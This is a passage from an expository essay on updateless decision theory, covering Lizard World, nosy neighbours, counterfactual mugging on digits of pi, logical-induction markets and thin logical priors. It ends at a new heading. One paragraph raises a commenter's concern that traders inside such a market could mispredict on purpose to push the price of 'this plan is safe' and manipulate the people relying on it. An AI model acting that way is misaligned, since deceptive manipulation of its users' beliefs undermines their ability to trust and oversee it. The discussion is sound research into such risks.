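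$$0.5 \times \$4{,}950 = \$2{,}475,$$

and a policy of refusing is worth $0.5R$. Once the reward exceeds $4,950, the updateless agent refuses to pay Omega.

The updateless agent refuses even though it can see that it is on Earth, where there are no lizards. An updateful agent would also refuse, but because of how the coin landed, while the updateless agent refuses for the sake of a reward in a world it knows it isn't in. As Demski notes, the lizards' offer is itself a kind of counterfactual mugging. The lizards have to exempt it from their rule, because otherwise an agent that refused Omega to please them would be breaking that rule.

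Few people would give Lizard World even odds. If its prior probability is $e$ and Earth has the rest, the agent refuses when

$$eR > (1-e) \times \$4{,}950.$$

| Prior probability of Lizard World | The agent refuses Omega if the reward exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $4,950 |
| 1 in 10 | $44,550 |
| 1 in 100 | $490,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about $4.95 billion |

A less probable world needs a larger reward to sway the agent, but a broad prior includes worlds with enormous rewards. Raising a reward from $10^3$ to $10^{1000}$ only changes the exponent, which might lengthen a program by ten bits. That cuts the program's weight to about a thousandth, while the reward becomes $10^{997}$ times as large. If the agent's utility is proportional to the reward and unbounded, low probability alone can't stop such worlds from swaying its decisions.

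A bound on utility helps. If no reward can be worth more to the agent than $1 million, Lizard World can't change its answer to Omega unless $e$ is above about 0.5%. The bound gives less protection when less is at stake on Earth. If the mugging were worth the full million, $e$ would have to be above one half to make the agent refuse, but for a mugging worth only $49.50, an $e$ of about 1 in 20,000 is enough. And $e$ has to include the probability of every world that rewards refusal, so many improbable worlds could together exceed the threshold.

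### Don't updateful agents obey imaginary gods too?

A commenter on Demski's essay asked whether any of this is special to updatelessness. An ordinary Bayesian might strongly believe in a god who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples. Such a person would avoid apples for life.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves a result of this kind about AIXI, an idealised updateful agent that learns from a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment. For any computable policy, the paper constructs a "dogmatic" universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy because deviating might lead to hell, meaning a reward of 0 forever. It does this by adding a single rigged environment to an ordinary universal prior. The rigged environment produces the observations that the ordinary prior predicts until the agent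 deviates from the policy, and then puts the agent in hell.

Suppose the rigged environment starts with 100 times the weight of everything else combined. As long as the agent conforms, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so those odds never change. The agent can find out whether hell is real only by deviating, which it expects to yield at most about 1% of the maximum reward. It therefore conforms as long as it expects more than that from the policy. A bad choice of universal prior could thus leave the agent with little more than 1% of the maximum reward.

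Demski accepted the comparison. He called the commenter's case the heaven/hell problem and his own the lizard world problem, and argued that updateless agents face the lizard world problem in addition to the heaven/hell problem. He also thinks the heaven/hell problem is easier to deal with, because an updateful agent has three kinds of protection. Evidence can lower the probability of a heaven or hell. An agent whose prior favours simplicity should either respond sensibly to that evidence or give such hypotheses little weight from the start, because they take longer to describe. The people who train the agent can also correct its estimates directly by giving it feedback about how valuable its options are.

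Evidence that leads an updateful agent to disregard a strange world does not always have the same effect on an updateless agent. Suppose an updateful agent starts with even odds on the god who forbids apples, then observes something 1,000 times as likely if there is no such god. It now gives the god a probability of about 0.1%. An updateless agent can respond in much the same way, since its policy can be to eat apples if it makes that observation. In the Lizard World case, the updateful agent stops caring about the lizards' rewards once it notices that it is on Earth. Noticing this makes no difference to the updateless agent, because the lizards reward the agent in their own world for what its policy prescribes on Earth. The reward therefore keeps its prior weight whatever the agent sees here.

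Feedback fails for the same reason. An updateless agent treats a trainer's correction as another observation that its policy can take as input, and the correction does not change the prior weight of Lizard World. Demski doubts that simplicity will solve the problem either.

The dogmatic prior makes the updateful agent's position look weaker than Demski suggests. The agent's observations can't rule out an environment designed to look normal for as long as the agent obeys, so it has to rely on feedback or on a prior that didn't favour that environment to begin with. Demski says only that we "mostly" trust simplicity priors here. Still, AIXI fears something in the world it seems to be in, while an updateful agent that knows it is on Earth has nothing to gain or lose from lizards elsewhere.

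### Do the rewards cancel out?

Demski claimed in an essay that an updateless agent with a broad prior "will probably not learn", because something in the prior will make it obey random orders from imaginary lizards. A commenter objected that for every world that rewards some behaviour, another may punish it. The agent's behaviour on Earth changes only if the worlds on one side outweigh those on the other.

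People had raised the same objection years earlier in *The counterfactual anti-mugging*, the thread that introduced No-mega. One participant invented MetaOmega, who pays $10,000 only to agents that No-mega would have left with nothing. Another argued that No-mega and its reverse are about equally likely to be watching, so the agent should base its decision mostly on Omega, who is standing in front of it.

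Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, though he still didn't think it likely that everything cancels. His revised claim is that unless someone designs the broad prior with this problem in mind, there will probably be many situations where other possibilities influence the agent more than its knowledge of its own branch does.

The revised claim is much easier to defend, because the rewards would have to cancel very closely. Suppose worlds that reward refusing Omega have a total weight of 1%, and worlds that reward paying have 0.9%, with the same reward $R$ in each. The agent then refuses if

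$$(0.01 - 0.009)R > 0.981 \times \$4{,}950,$$

which means a reward above about $4.9 million. Without the opposing worlds, the threshold was $490,050, so near-cancellation has raised it tenfold. That is useful if rewards are bounded, but not if they can be of any size. Nor does Solomonoff's prior guarantee that opposite worlds come so close. If the program that rewards refusal is a single bit shorter than the one that rewards paying, it has twice the weight.

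Differences in description length can also help the agent. A participant in another LessWrong discussion argued that a No-mega who reasons about how the agent would treat Omega must be more complicated than Omega, because describing No-mega's world requires describing Omega's. If this takes 100 extra bits, No-mega's world has less than $10^{-30}$ of the weight of Omega's, and No-mega would have to pay over $10^{33}$ dollars to make the agent refuse. This argument would work against a No-mega who targets one specific game on Earth.

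Demski suggests that the lizards could instead reward or punish what the agent does in many worlds at once. Their program could then be shorter, because it wouldn't have to single out Earth. If utility is bounded, they would also have less to offer for the agent's behaviour on Earth in particular, which Demski finds somewhat reassuring. But they could reserve the whole reward for agents that refuse every mugging in every other world, in which case paying Omega once on Earth would forfeit all of it.

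### Could a reasonable prior leave such worlds out?

The commenter who brought up the god and the apples also asked why a "good" or "reasonable" prior wouldn't solve the problem, since it would presumably give such gods a low probability. If the lizards' prior weight is low enough relative to the rewards on offer, the agent pays Omega as usual.

Demski argues that agents need broad priors in order to learn. Leaving out strange worlds requires knowing in advance which ones are nonsense, and he thinks that is hard to know without learning. If the designer excludes a world that turns out to be actual, the agent can't recognise it, however much evidence it sees. An updateful agent can safely start with a lot of nonsense in its prior because it will soon stop believing most of it.

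The commenter saw this as a problem for philosophy, which has yet to work out what our priors should contain, and doubted that it had much to do with learning. Demski agreed that the two questions are close. In his essay, an imaginary critic says that a prior should be neither so broad that the agent sacrifices utility to worlds we don't believe in, nor so well informed that it turns down trades we would happily endorse. That is a good description of what a thin prior has to achieve, but it uses our own beliefs as the standard and so assumes that we already know what they are. (Demski would rather change the rule so that the agent eventually learns in spite of the strange worlds.)

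### Nosy neighbours

The lizards influence the agent by offering it something, but other worlds can also matter if what happens in them is valuable in itself. Demski illustrates this with an AI that has to find out what people want. Its designers have narrowed human values down to rainbows or puppies, which they consider equally likely. If people value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and filling it with puppies is worth nothing. If they value puppies, which are harder to produce in bulk, puppies are worth 90 and rainbows nothing. The AI needs at most three seconds after starting up to tell which world it is in.

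Whether it makes any use of this depends on how far the values reach. Suppose first that people care only about what the AI makes in their own world. Then suppose that they care equally about what it *would have made* in the other one. Demski calculates the expected value of all four policies in both cases:

| Policy | Only their own world counts | Both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
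| always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| make what people in that world value | 95 | 95 |
| make what they don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first case, the updateless AI looks at the world it is in and gives people what they want, just as an updateful one would. In the second, its observations no longer matter, and it makes rainbows everywhere. A universe full of rainbows now has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 = 50 wherever the AI makes it, while a universe full of puppies has an expected value of 0.5 × 90 = 45. Giving people what they want therefore has no higher expected value than giving them the opposite.

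Hypotheses of the second sort are called *nosy neighbours*, a name Demski credits to a researcher who goes by Diffractor. They can cause trouble even when people care less about the other world than about their own. If people value things in the other world at a fraction $k$ of their value at home, giving each world what its people want there is still worth 95, and making rainbows everywhere is worth $50(1 + k)$. The AI ignores what it observes if $k$ is above 0.9. If puppies were worth only 50, $k$ would have to be above 0.5. The threshold is the value of puppies divided by the value of rainbows.

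*Geometric UDT*, written a year after the Lizard World essay, explains how something in a world where people love puppies could depend on what the AI would have done in a world where they love rainbows. A world can contain what Demski calls windows to other worlds. For example, someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world. Mathematics would also be enough, since somewhere it contains a good description of both worlds. The Game of Life is a simple mathematical system of cells that live and die by fixed rules. A person who cares about what happens in it, and not only in the copies running on actual computers, already has nosy values.

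The effect can arise even if people care only about their own world. Omega might simulate the rainbow world from inside the puppy world and create or destroy puppies depending on what the AI does in the simulation. Lizard World works the same way, because what happens to the agent there depends on its policy for Earth.

A designer could give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero. Demski rejects this because human values may well be nosy. A commenter replied that if they are, the AI is right to make rainbows everywhere. If neither hypothesis makes it matter which universe we are in, the AI has no reason to find out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make.

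Demski agrees if even odds on rainbows and puppies best describe what people want. He thinks the odds might instead describe people's uncertainty about their true values. In that case, if people love puppies, making rainbows everywhere is a catastrophe that the AI could have avoided by looking. In the discussion of *Geometric UDT*, the commenter wondered whether this distinction still holds when both hypotheses are nosy, since the expected values are the same either way.

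The two policies do have the same expected value, but they carry different risks. Making rainbows everywhere is worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies. Giving people in each world what they value is worth 100 or 90. Demski prefers the second policy because it does reasonably well by people's true values, whichever they are. The commenter would decide by expected value, as would an updateless agent with this prior.

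## Can an agent be updateless about mathematics?

The worlds in the last section were strange but possible. An agent with limited computing time also has to give weight to impossible worlds. Until it works out whether some digit of pi is even, it has to plan for both answers, although only one is consistent with the rest of mathematics. A *logical fact* is a truth that computation or proof alone can settle, and *logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about logical facts that the agent has not had time to compute. Benson-Tilsen posed the problem of thin priors for this kind of uncertainty. He credits the name and a crisper version of the idea to "Jessica", probably Jessica Taylor, his co-author on a paper about logical uncertainty.

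### Mugging with a digit of pi

Suppose Omega plays counterfactual mugging with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi instead of a coin, counting an even digit as tails and an odd one as heads. An agent that hasn't computed the digit assigns a probability of one half each to even and odd, so under its prior the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as with a coin. The agent then computes the digit and finds that it is 8, which counts as tails.

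After a coin lands tails, the agent can say that it might have landed heads. But the digit is even by mathematical necessity, so there is no possible world in which the agent receives the $10,000, and paying now seems pointless.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, an earlier LessWrong post, presents a problem for agents that update on mathematical facts. Imagine an AI that can't compute the digit and has to write a program that will face Omega in its place. The program will have time to compute the digit, and the AI gets whatever the program wins. The AI only has to decide whether the program pays when the digit is even. This choice is equivalent to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi will take this bet, so it writes a program that pays. But if the same AI faced Omega itself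 and updated on learning that the digit was even, it would refuse to pay. To make the same choice in both cases, it seems to need a permanently fixed "logical prior" and to keep caring about worlds where arithmetic is false. The post ends with a request for a solution.

One participant in the discussion thought the agent should refuse to pay. The agent learns only which of its possible worlds it is in from a coin toss, whereas from a digit of pi it learns something about the whole collection of worlds, perhaps that some of them don't belong in it. It may then reassess its entire strategy. This difference is real, but it doesn't affect the argument about the successor, since the AI still expects to gain by writing a program that pays.

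Others doubted that the game makes sense. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, but no correct verification could show that. One suggestion was that Omega should add the false statement that the digit is even to its axioms and then compare the lengths of proofs. Every sentence would then have a proof, but "the agent pays" may have a much shorter one than "the agent refuses", and Omega could accept whichever has the shorter proof. This fails if the digit is easy to compute, because Omega then has a short proof of a contradiction and so a short proof of everything. A commenter replied that a logical fact perhaps works as a coin only if it is harder to settle than the agent's policy.

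Omega can also avoid the impossible question by estimating, before anyone can compute the digit, how likely the agent is to pay if the digit turns out to be even. If the digit turns out to be odd, Omega pays the $10,000 with that probability. Nothing in this game is impossible, and an agent that considers the game beforehand wants to be one that pays.

A comment on *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* proposes treating the uncertainty as ordinary ignorance about which number Omega chose to look at. For example, if Omega uses the first digit of some enormous tower of exponents, Benford's law makes low digits more common than high ones, so the digit is odd about 61% of the time and paying is worth about $6,050. The calculation no longer includes impossible worlds, because the agent is unsure about Omega rather than about mathematics. But an agent that knew from the start which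 digit Omega would use can't describe its uncertainty this way.

### The caring measure

Benson-Tilsen begins his argument with a physical coin. Before the toss, an updateful agent wants to pay if the coin lands tails, but after seeing tails it wants to refuse. He describes this as a change in what the agent cares about, and calls the weights it uses to trade off between worlds its *caring measure*.

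We can call this a change in caring, even though the agent wants money throughout and has only learned how the coin landed, because the updateless sum consists of products $P(w)\,U(w, \pi)$. If we double the probability of one world and halve every utility in it, each product stays the same, and so does the agent's choice. (The probabilities no longer sum to one, but rescaling them all doesn't change which policy is best.) We therefore can't tell from an agent's choices whether it thinks a world is likely or cares a lot about what happens there. Benson-Tilsen doubts that one can cleanly separate a wish to affect only real worlds from uncertainty about which worlds are real. The agent's observations always fit several worlds, and it has to weigh those worlds against each other somehow.

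The argument then carries over to mathematics:

1. An agent with limited time can't compute everything, so it gives some weight to worlds where the 10,000th digit of pi is odd.
2. Later it computes the digit and drops those worlds.
3. Its caring measure has changed, so it now refuses trades that it wanted before.
4. Its earlier self could foresee this, and had a reason to bind or rewrite its later self before the computation finished.

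An agent is *reflectively stable* if it is largely content to let its later self keep making decisions the same way. Benson-Tilsen thinks a safe AI arguably needs some form of this property, and an agent that updates on logical facts seems to lack it.

The agent can't avoid this problem by giving weight only to possible worlds, because it would have to know every digit to know which worlds are possible. Standard probability theory requires that knowledge, since anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be equally certain of whatever follows from them. Assigning a 50% probability to the digit being even therefore violates the theory's rules, and a theory of logical uncertainty has to relax them.

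With a physical coin, an updateless agent can fix its prior and use a policy that takes the result of the flip as an input. This works because the agent learns the result at one identifiable moment, when it looks, so the designer can write down the prior beforehand without including the result. But nobody can write down a probability for each of infinitely many mathematical sentences, so the prior has to be a program that calculates probabilities as the agent needs them. The longer the program runs, the more logical facts affect the probabilities it produces. An agent that never conditions on a mathematical fact may still find, after thinking for longer, that its prior assigns that fact a probability close to 1.

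### A market that learns by itself

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) deals with the relaxed rules and gives an algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences such as "this long-running computation outputs 3". The algorithm runs a market in which simple programs trade shares in sentences. A share pays $1 once its sentence is proved, and its price serves as the sentence's probability.

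Suppose a share in "the 10,000th digit of pi is even" costs 50 cents. A trader that computes the digit and finds it is even buys shares, which pushes the price towards $1, and doubles its money when the proof arrives. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Prices therefore can't stay bad forever in a way that such a trader could detect. The market often predicts the result of a long computation well before it finishes, based on the results of shorter ones.

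*Universal Inductors*, a follow-up post, describes a variant meant to suit updateless decision theory. Its market receives no theorems. At every stage its prices form a probability distribution over infinite strings of bits, and each bit can stand for a mathematical sentence. Conditioning this distribution on the axioms of arithmetic gives beliefs about arithmetic, and conditioning it on the axioms of set theory gives beliefs about set theory. Since a theory enters only through conditioning, an updateless agent could apparently leave the theory out of its prior and have its policy respond to the theory instead.

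Benson-Tilsen shows with an example that such a market updates anyway. Let $d$ be the $10^{100}$th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1, and let $A$ be enough axioms of arithmetic to define it. If $P_n$ is the market's distribution at stage $n$, then at best

$$P_{10}(d = 0 \mid A) \approx 0.5,$$

while $P_{10^{100}}(d = 0 \mid A)$ is close to 1 or close to 0, whichever is correct. The agent conditions on the same axioms both times and never on the digit. Between the two stages, some traders had time to compute the digit, and they moved the price by betting on it.

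If Omega asks for $100 when $d$ is 0, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 by the early prices. Suppose $d$ is 0 and the late prices give this a probability of 0.999999. By the late prices, the chance of winning $10,000 is worth one cent, and the policy of paying is worth about −$99.99. An agent that applies the updateless rule with the late prices as its prior therefore refuses to pay.

*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an agent of this kind. One part of it outputs logical facts, and another uses the market's probabilities to choose a policy for responding to them. The post concludes that the market represents uncertainty about which theory the agent is dealing with, which differs from uncertainty about what computations output. A powerful market can predict pi even without the axioms, because a short program prints its digits forever, whereas a string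 that agrees with pi for a long time and then departs from it has a longer description. If describing the departure takes 20 extra bits, the altered string has roughly a millionth of pi's weight, far below the 1/101 that an agent needs in order to pay Omega.

Benson-Tilsen says that once the computation has finished and output 0, a designer cannot get a reasonable estimate from the late market of the probabilities it would have assigned had the digit been 1. Conditioning on $d = 1$ requires dividing by a probability close to zero, and traders have had little reason to get the prices right for that case. The designer also cannot find where the digit came in and delete it, because many traders may have computed it by different methods, some as a step in another calculation, and their bets may have affected the prices of other sentences. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, a post by Diffractor,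 goes further and denies that there is any objective fact about what one's beliefs would be if the digits of pi were different.

### Four requirements

Benson-Tilsen lists four requirements for a thin logical prior. Some simple priors meet only one or two of them.

A thin prior should take in no new logical facts when the agent calculates it more precisely. He counts a fact as taken in once the prior starts to penalise worlds where the fact is false. The market prices fail this requirement, as we saw with the digit of pi. He would accept a prior that is "updateless enough", and suggests judging this by whether the agent is reflectively stable. The designer may also build in some logical facts from the start. The agent will then refuse to pay Omega when the bet depends on those facts, but this doesn't make it less stable, because no earlier version of it believed otherwise.

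The prior should also account for the consequences of policies. An agent can immediately calculate a prior that treats every sentence as a separate toss of a fair coin, and further thought never changes it. But this prior gives Omega's payment the same probability whether or not the agent would pay, so the agent refuses to pay.

The agent must also be able to learn from computations. The coin-toss prior would fail here even if the designer added the rules of Omega's game, because nothing in it connects the digits of pi with the programs that compute them. The agent could run such a program and learn nothing from the result, like the agent that didn't know what the computation had to do with the envelopes.

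Finally, the prior should be "thin, not small". A small prior is a finite set of beliefs that the agent calculates once and then uses to decide what to compute next, such as a saved copy of the market's early prices. An agent with a small prior is probably stable, but only trivially, because its designers can say only that it does whatever looked best at one moment. Benson-Tilsen wants a prior that supports more specific predictions about the agent's behaviour. He would accept a small one if it could learn from later computations and its designers understood it well enough.

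It is hard to keep new facts out of a prior that also covers the consequences of policies and allows learning. The requirements don't contradict each other outright. A prior could satisfy

$$P(\text{even}) = 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{even} \mid \text{the program prints 8}) \approx 1.$$

An agent with this prior would pay Omega because it compares policies at even odds. It could still use the digit in other decisions because its policy can depend on what the program prints.

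Such a prior is hard to calculate. Suppose Omega uses the output of a long-running program F as its coin and asks for money if F outputs 1. The agent is considering the policy "pay if program G outputs 1", where G is a rewritten version of F that always gives the same output. To see that this policy pays whenever Omega asks, the agent has to discover that F and G agree. The designer wants the agent to discover this logical fact, but a method that is good at discovering such facts may also discover what F outputs, which the prior should leave open.

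The designer could make the result of every computation an input to the policy, so that the agent plans its response to each result in advance. But comparing those policies also takes computation, whose results are not among the inputs. If the designer adds them, the agent has more complicated policies to compare, which takes still more computation.

### What kind of object would it be?

Benson-Tilsen suggests three mathematical types for a thin prior. The simplest is a probability distribution over infinite binary sequences, written $\Delta(2^\omega)$. If we number all the sentences of mathematics, a 1 in the $n$th place can mean that the $n$th sentence is true and a 0 that it is false, so each sequence assigns every sentence a truth value, rightly or wrongly. We may want to exclude sequences that break the rules of propositional logic, for instance by making a sentence and its negation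 both true. Sequences with a wrong digit of pi would remain, because finding the mistake takes arithmetic. Benson-Tilsen adds that an agent should be able to calculate the probability of any finite list of computational results in time that grows reasonably with the length of the list.

Researchers studying logical uncertainty have built explicit priors over sentences, though they weren't trying to make the priors thin. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* discusses one by Demski that draws sentences at random, and a modified version that draws programs that print lists of sentences. Since a program can print forever, the modified version can give positive probability to Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers that has infinitely many axioms. But if a prior covers only consistent theories, accepting those axioms settles every digit of pi at once.

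An earlier attempt, *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), allowed inconsistent theories. It gives each complete theory a "quality" between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the theory satisfies a randomly chosen consistency constraint. Only consistent theories have a quality of 1. If a theory with a wrong digit of pi breaks one constraint in a million, its quality is 0.999999. A statement gets the quality of the best theory that contains it. The attempt ran into trouble when Omega had to evaluate a statement such as "if this digit were different, the agent would pay".

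Benson-Tilsen's second type is designed for statements of that kind. It is a map that takes a list $\bar{o}$ of assumed computational results and returns a distribution $P[\bar{o}]$. The number $P[\bar{o}](\varphi)$ is the agent's best guess at whether $\varphi$ is true in the counterfactual world where computations come out as $\bar{o}$ specifies. If adding any further result $\psi$ to the list always gives

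$$P[\bar{o} \cup \{\psi\}](\varphi) = \frac{P[\bar{o}](\varphi \wedge \psi)}{P[\bar{o}](\psi)},$$

then assuming a result is the same as conditioning on it, and the map contains nothing that a single fixed distribution doesn't.

Causal reasoning violates this condition. Suppose storms come on 20% of days, and a barometer reads low before 90% of storms and on 10% of other days. Conditioning on a low reading raises the probability of a storm to about 69%. But if someone pushes the needle down, the probability stays at 20%. A map can represent both kinds of supposition, but the formula can represent only conditioning.

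For logical facts, the more general type would let the agent have sensible beliefs about a world where F outputs 1 even after F has output 0, a case where the right-hand side of the formula would divide by a number at or near zero. Benson-Tilsen mentions a further refinement that separates the facts the agent treats as background from those it supposes and those it leaves open. A designer using it would have to decide which parts of mathematics stay the same when one digit changes.

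In either of these types, we can also replace each distribution with a map from acts to distributions. The prior then describes the world separately for each act the agent might perform. In the button problem, it would describe one world where the agent takes half and another where it takes everything, so the agent would never have to condition on an act it was sure it wouldn't perform.

The type doesn't specify how to fill in those pictures, and an obvious method, searching for proofs of what each act would bring, fails. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey that lists updatelessness about logic among the open problems of decision theory, describes an agent that uses this method to choose between $5 and $10. Suppose it finds a proof that if it takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0. It then takes the $5. Because it doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic any "if" statement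 with a false first half is true, what it proved is correct. Löb's theorem says that if one can prove that a proof of some sentence would make the sentence true, then one can prove the sentence. The agent therefore finds the proof if it searches for long enough, and takes the $5 instead of the $10.

### Adding no information

For ordinary uncertainty, the *maximum-entropy prior* is a standard way to use some information without assuming anything more. It spreads probability as evenly as the information allows. If we know only that a die shows an even number, this prior gives 2, 4 and 6 a probability of one third each. Benson-Tilsen wants the counterpart for logic, a state of belief that includes the computational results the agent has been given but adds no further logical information.

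The comparison makes the aim clearer, but the method doesn't transfer easily. Learning that a die landed even rules out three faces, and we know immediately which ones. The axioms of arithmetic rule out every wrong digit of pi, but we have to compute to find out which digits are wrong. If we assign probability only to worlds that satisfy all the axioms, every digit has a probability of 0 or 1. If we ignore what the axioms imply, we are back to treating digits like coin tosses, and the agent can't tell what its policies lead to. A thin prior would have to include some implications and leave out others. Benson-Tilsen puts the puzzle as "how can you meta-think without doing any actual thinking?"

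He also suspects that the problem may have no purely mathematical answer. Probabilities and utilities are partly subjective, and perhaps counterfactuals are too. If so, what counts as a good thin prior may depend partly on human judgement. A commenter agreed, but thought there should be a solution if we require only that the prior is not actively bad.

The same commenter was more worried about whether the market's prices deserve trust. Some traders may have goals of their own and may predict badly on purpose to influence the people who rely on the market's predictions. A trader that has made $1,000 from honest bets could spend $50 of it on raising the price of "this plan is safe". It would lose money, and in the long run the market limits what it can spend. But at any finite time, the market's users have reason to doubt its prices, even if it has run for more than long enough to learn every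 logical fact they know.

The commenter preferred to study this as a problem about belief, without decision theory. Someone replied that this version is probably more widely useful, but that the decision-theoretic version is more compelling because of an apparent paradox: every logical fact one learns seems to change one's caring measure, which one would naturally think of as fixed. They wondered whether maximising expected utility might be wrong. The two problems also make each other worse. An updateful agent would stop relying on a manipulated price once the market had corrected it, but an updateless agent that used the early prices as its fixed prior would keep relying on it.

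### Putting questions to an earlier self

Diffractor (2024) offers a partial construction in *UDT1.01*. The agent defers to its earlier beliefs about mathematics, but its earlier self can't have formed an opinion on every question that might come up. Its earlier beliefs therefore have to be an algorithm that its later self can query. The market in *Logical Induction* doesn't work this way. Its traders may base a bet on the price of any other sentence, so finding one price requires calculating the whole set.

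If the early algorithm has unlimited computing time, it will compute the digit. *UDT1.01* limits its computing time to an amount proportional to the length of the question. A trillion has 12 zeros and a quadrillion has 15, so the algorithm gets only about a quarter more time for a digit of pi that is a thousand times further along. That isn't nearly enough to compute the digit, so the algorithm still assigns even odds and the agent pays Omega.

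Few people would pay if Omega used the third digit of pi, the 4 in 3.14, and the time limit gives a reason to treat that case differently. Suppose Omega instead uses a sequence with 0 in every even place and 1 in every odd place, and asks for money because of the bit in place 206,892,346. Anyone who understands the question can tell that this bit is 0, so the agent refuses.

Oddly, whether the agent pays under this rule can depend on how Omega writes down a number. If Omega writes "the billionth digit" as a billion ones joined by plus signs, asking the question takes months, and by then the agent has had time to compute the digit and keeps its money. Diffractor counts this as an advantage, because a designer can use a long encoding to let the agent think harder about a particular question.

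A commenter thought the amount of computation was beside the point. What matters, on this view, is whether the agent trusts that Omega had not worked out the digit before making the offer, and that it really would have paid. The objection is reasonable, though with these stakes the agent would need to be very suspicious before it refused. Let $s$ be the prior probability that Omega chose a digit it already knew to be even. Paying is then worth

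$$(1 - s) \times \$4{,}950 - s \times \$100,$$

which is positive as long as $s$ is below about 0.98.

Diffractor builds a market that can answer single questions by imagining a hotel with infinitely many floors, where all sentences of length $n$ are on floor $n$. Traders start on the ground floor with money from the bank and carry it upwards, betting as they go. A bet may depend only on prices from the same or lower floors and the same or earlier days. Each price therefore depends on finitely many others, and the agent can calculate it without calculating the rest. A trader can't overspend, however many sentences it might bet on, because on each floor it has only the money it brought up and whatever it left there the day before. The same method works for other ways of grouping sentences, provided each group is finite and depends on finitely many others.

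An agent that keeps consulting the market's prices from the same early day can get probabilities for new sentences without running the market long enough to learn the distant digits. This comes close to a prior that is "updateless enough". But the construction doesn't guarantee that the traders have learned enough by that day for the prior to cover what the agent's policies lead to. Diffractor could not get the market to work inside the decision algorithm it was meant for, and encouraged others to try. The sequence's index lists five of ten planned posts, and the algorithm was due in the eighth.

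## From which point in its own history should the agent choose its policy?

An agent that always consults market prices from the same early day takes its prior from its own past. Its designer only has to pick a day instead of writing down a thin prior. But the agent's beliefs change from day to day, so which policy looks best depends on the day the designer picks.

Suppose engineers finish designing an AI on Monday. On Tuesday, Omega reads the design and predicts whether the AI would pay in the counterfactual mugging with the 10,000th digit of pi. On Wednesday, the engineers switch the AI on, and it knows nothing about Omega. By Thursday morning it has read about the game, including the $10,000 and the prediction. That afternoon it computes the digit and gets 8, and on Friday Omega asks for $100. For each moment, the table shows how much more a policy of paying is worth than a policy of refusing,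 given the beliefs available then.

| When the policy is chosen | Evidential theory | Causal theory |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, by the engineers' beliefs | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| Wednesday, at switch-on | −$50 | −$50 |
| Thursday morning | +$4,950 | −$50 |
| Friday | −$100 | −$100 |

Under evidential theory, the best policy is to pay if the agent chooses at the earliest of the four moments, to refuse on Wednesday, to pay on Thursday morning and to refuse on Friday. The agent should refuse on Wednesday because it doesn't yet know that paying could benefit it, and on Friday because it knows that paying won't. Under causal theory, the best policy on Thursday morning is instead to refuse, because Omega made its prediction on Tuesday and nothing the agent commits to afterwards can cause it. For a causal theorist, the best policy therefore depends on both what the agent knows and what its policy can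 still influence.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, make the point about influence for Newcomb's problem. If the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth, an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) and compares policies from any time after birth still takes both boxes. From a time before birth, one could imagine the agent altering its own genes so that it takes one box. The causal value of a policy *ex ante* (before the agent faces the problem) therefore depends on how far back the policy is evaluated. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by using an evidential value in their proofs. This makes influence irrelevant, but an evidential value can still change with what the agent knows, as the table shows.

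Cooper and colleagues' main proposal would let a causal agent take one box without choosing its policy from an earlier point in its history. If Omega predicts by simulating the agent, the agent may be unsure whether it is the simulation. At even odds, taking only the opaque box instead of both loses $1,000 if the agent is real and puts $1,000,000 in the box if it is the simulation, for an average gain of $499,500. They prove that beliefs of this general kind can make the best *ex ante* policy acceptable to a causal agent whenever the prediction varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities of acting. When the prediction can change abruptly, they show that in some problems no reasonable beliefs of this kind make that policy acceptable.

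A LessWrong essay, *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, applies the same idea to counterfactual mugging, where it fits less well. Omega is supposed to be honest, but it would be misleading the simulated agent. Omega could also simulate an agent that makes decisions the same way but has different goals. If that agent wants staplers, it has no reason to pay so that the original can have more paperclips.

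### Which beliefs came first?

Meacham's rule seems to settle the question of timing. It tells an agent to follow the strategy $S$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_w ic(w : S)\,iu(w).$$

where $ic$ and $iu$ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. Of the readings of "initial" that he lists, Meacham finds the agent's actual first beliefs an uncomfortable choice, because they seem as arbitrary as its last. He prefers the beliefs the agent ought to have with no evidence, but those don't come from any moment in its life, so someone still has to say what they are.

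The formula also takes the agent's goals from the past. Meacham elsewhere imagines an agent that starts out valuing only the happiness of sentient beings and later comes to value only money. Under this rule, it would go on promoting happiness for the rest of its life. He offers a variant that uses the agent's current utilities and averages over what it now thinks its initial probabilities might have been. Suppose an agent is 70% sure that it began with even odds on Omega's coin, and 30% sure that it began by knowing the coin would land tails. Paying is then worth

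$$0.7 \times \$4{,}950 - 0.3 \times \$100 = \$3{,}435,$$

so the agent pays. The variant suits agents that don't remember their first beliefs, though it makes their decisions depend on how well they can reconstruct them.

Choosing a policy from the agent's starting point doesn't help if the agent already knew the troublesome fact then. In a footnote, Meacham supposes that the agent facing the transparent boxes has their contents encoded in its initial probabilities. It takes both boxes and ends up poor, even if it is an evidential agent with the power to bind itself. He doesn't count this against evidential theory, because the agent never expected that taking one box would make it rich. It has no earlier self that would have wanted something different, much like the agent in the button problem that starts with a database of proofs.

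### Becoming one's own successor

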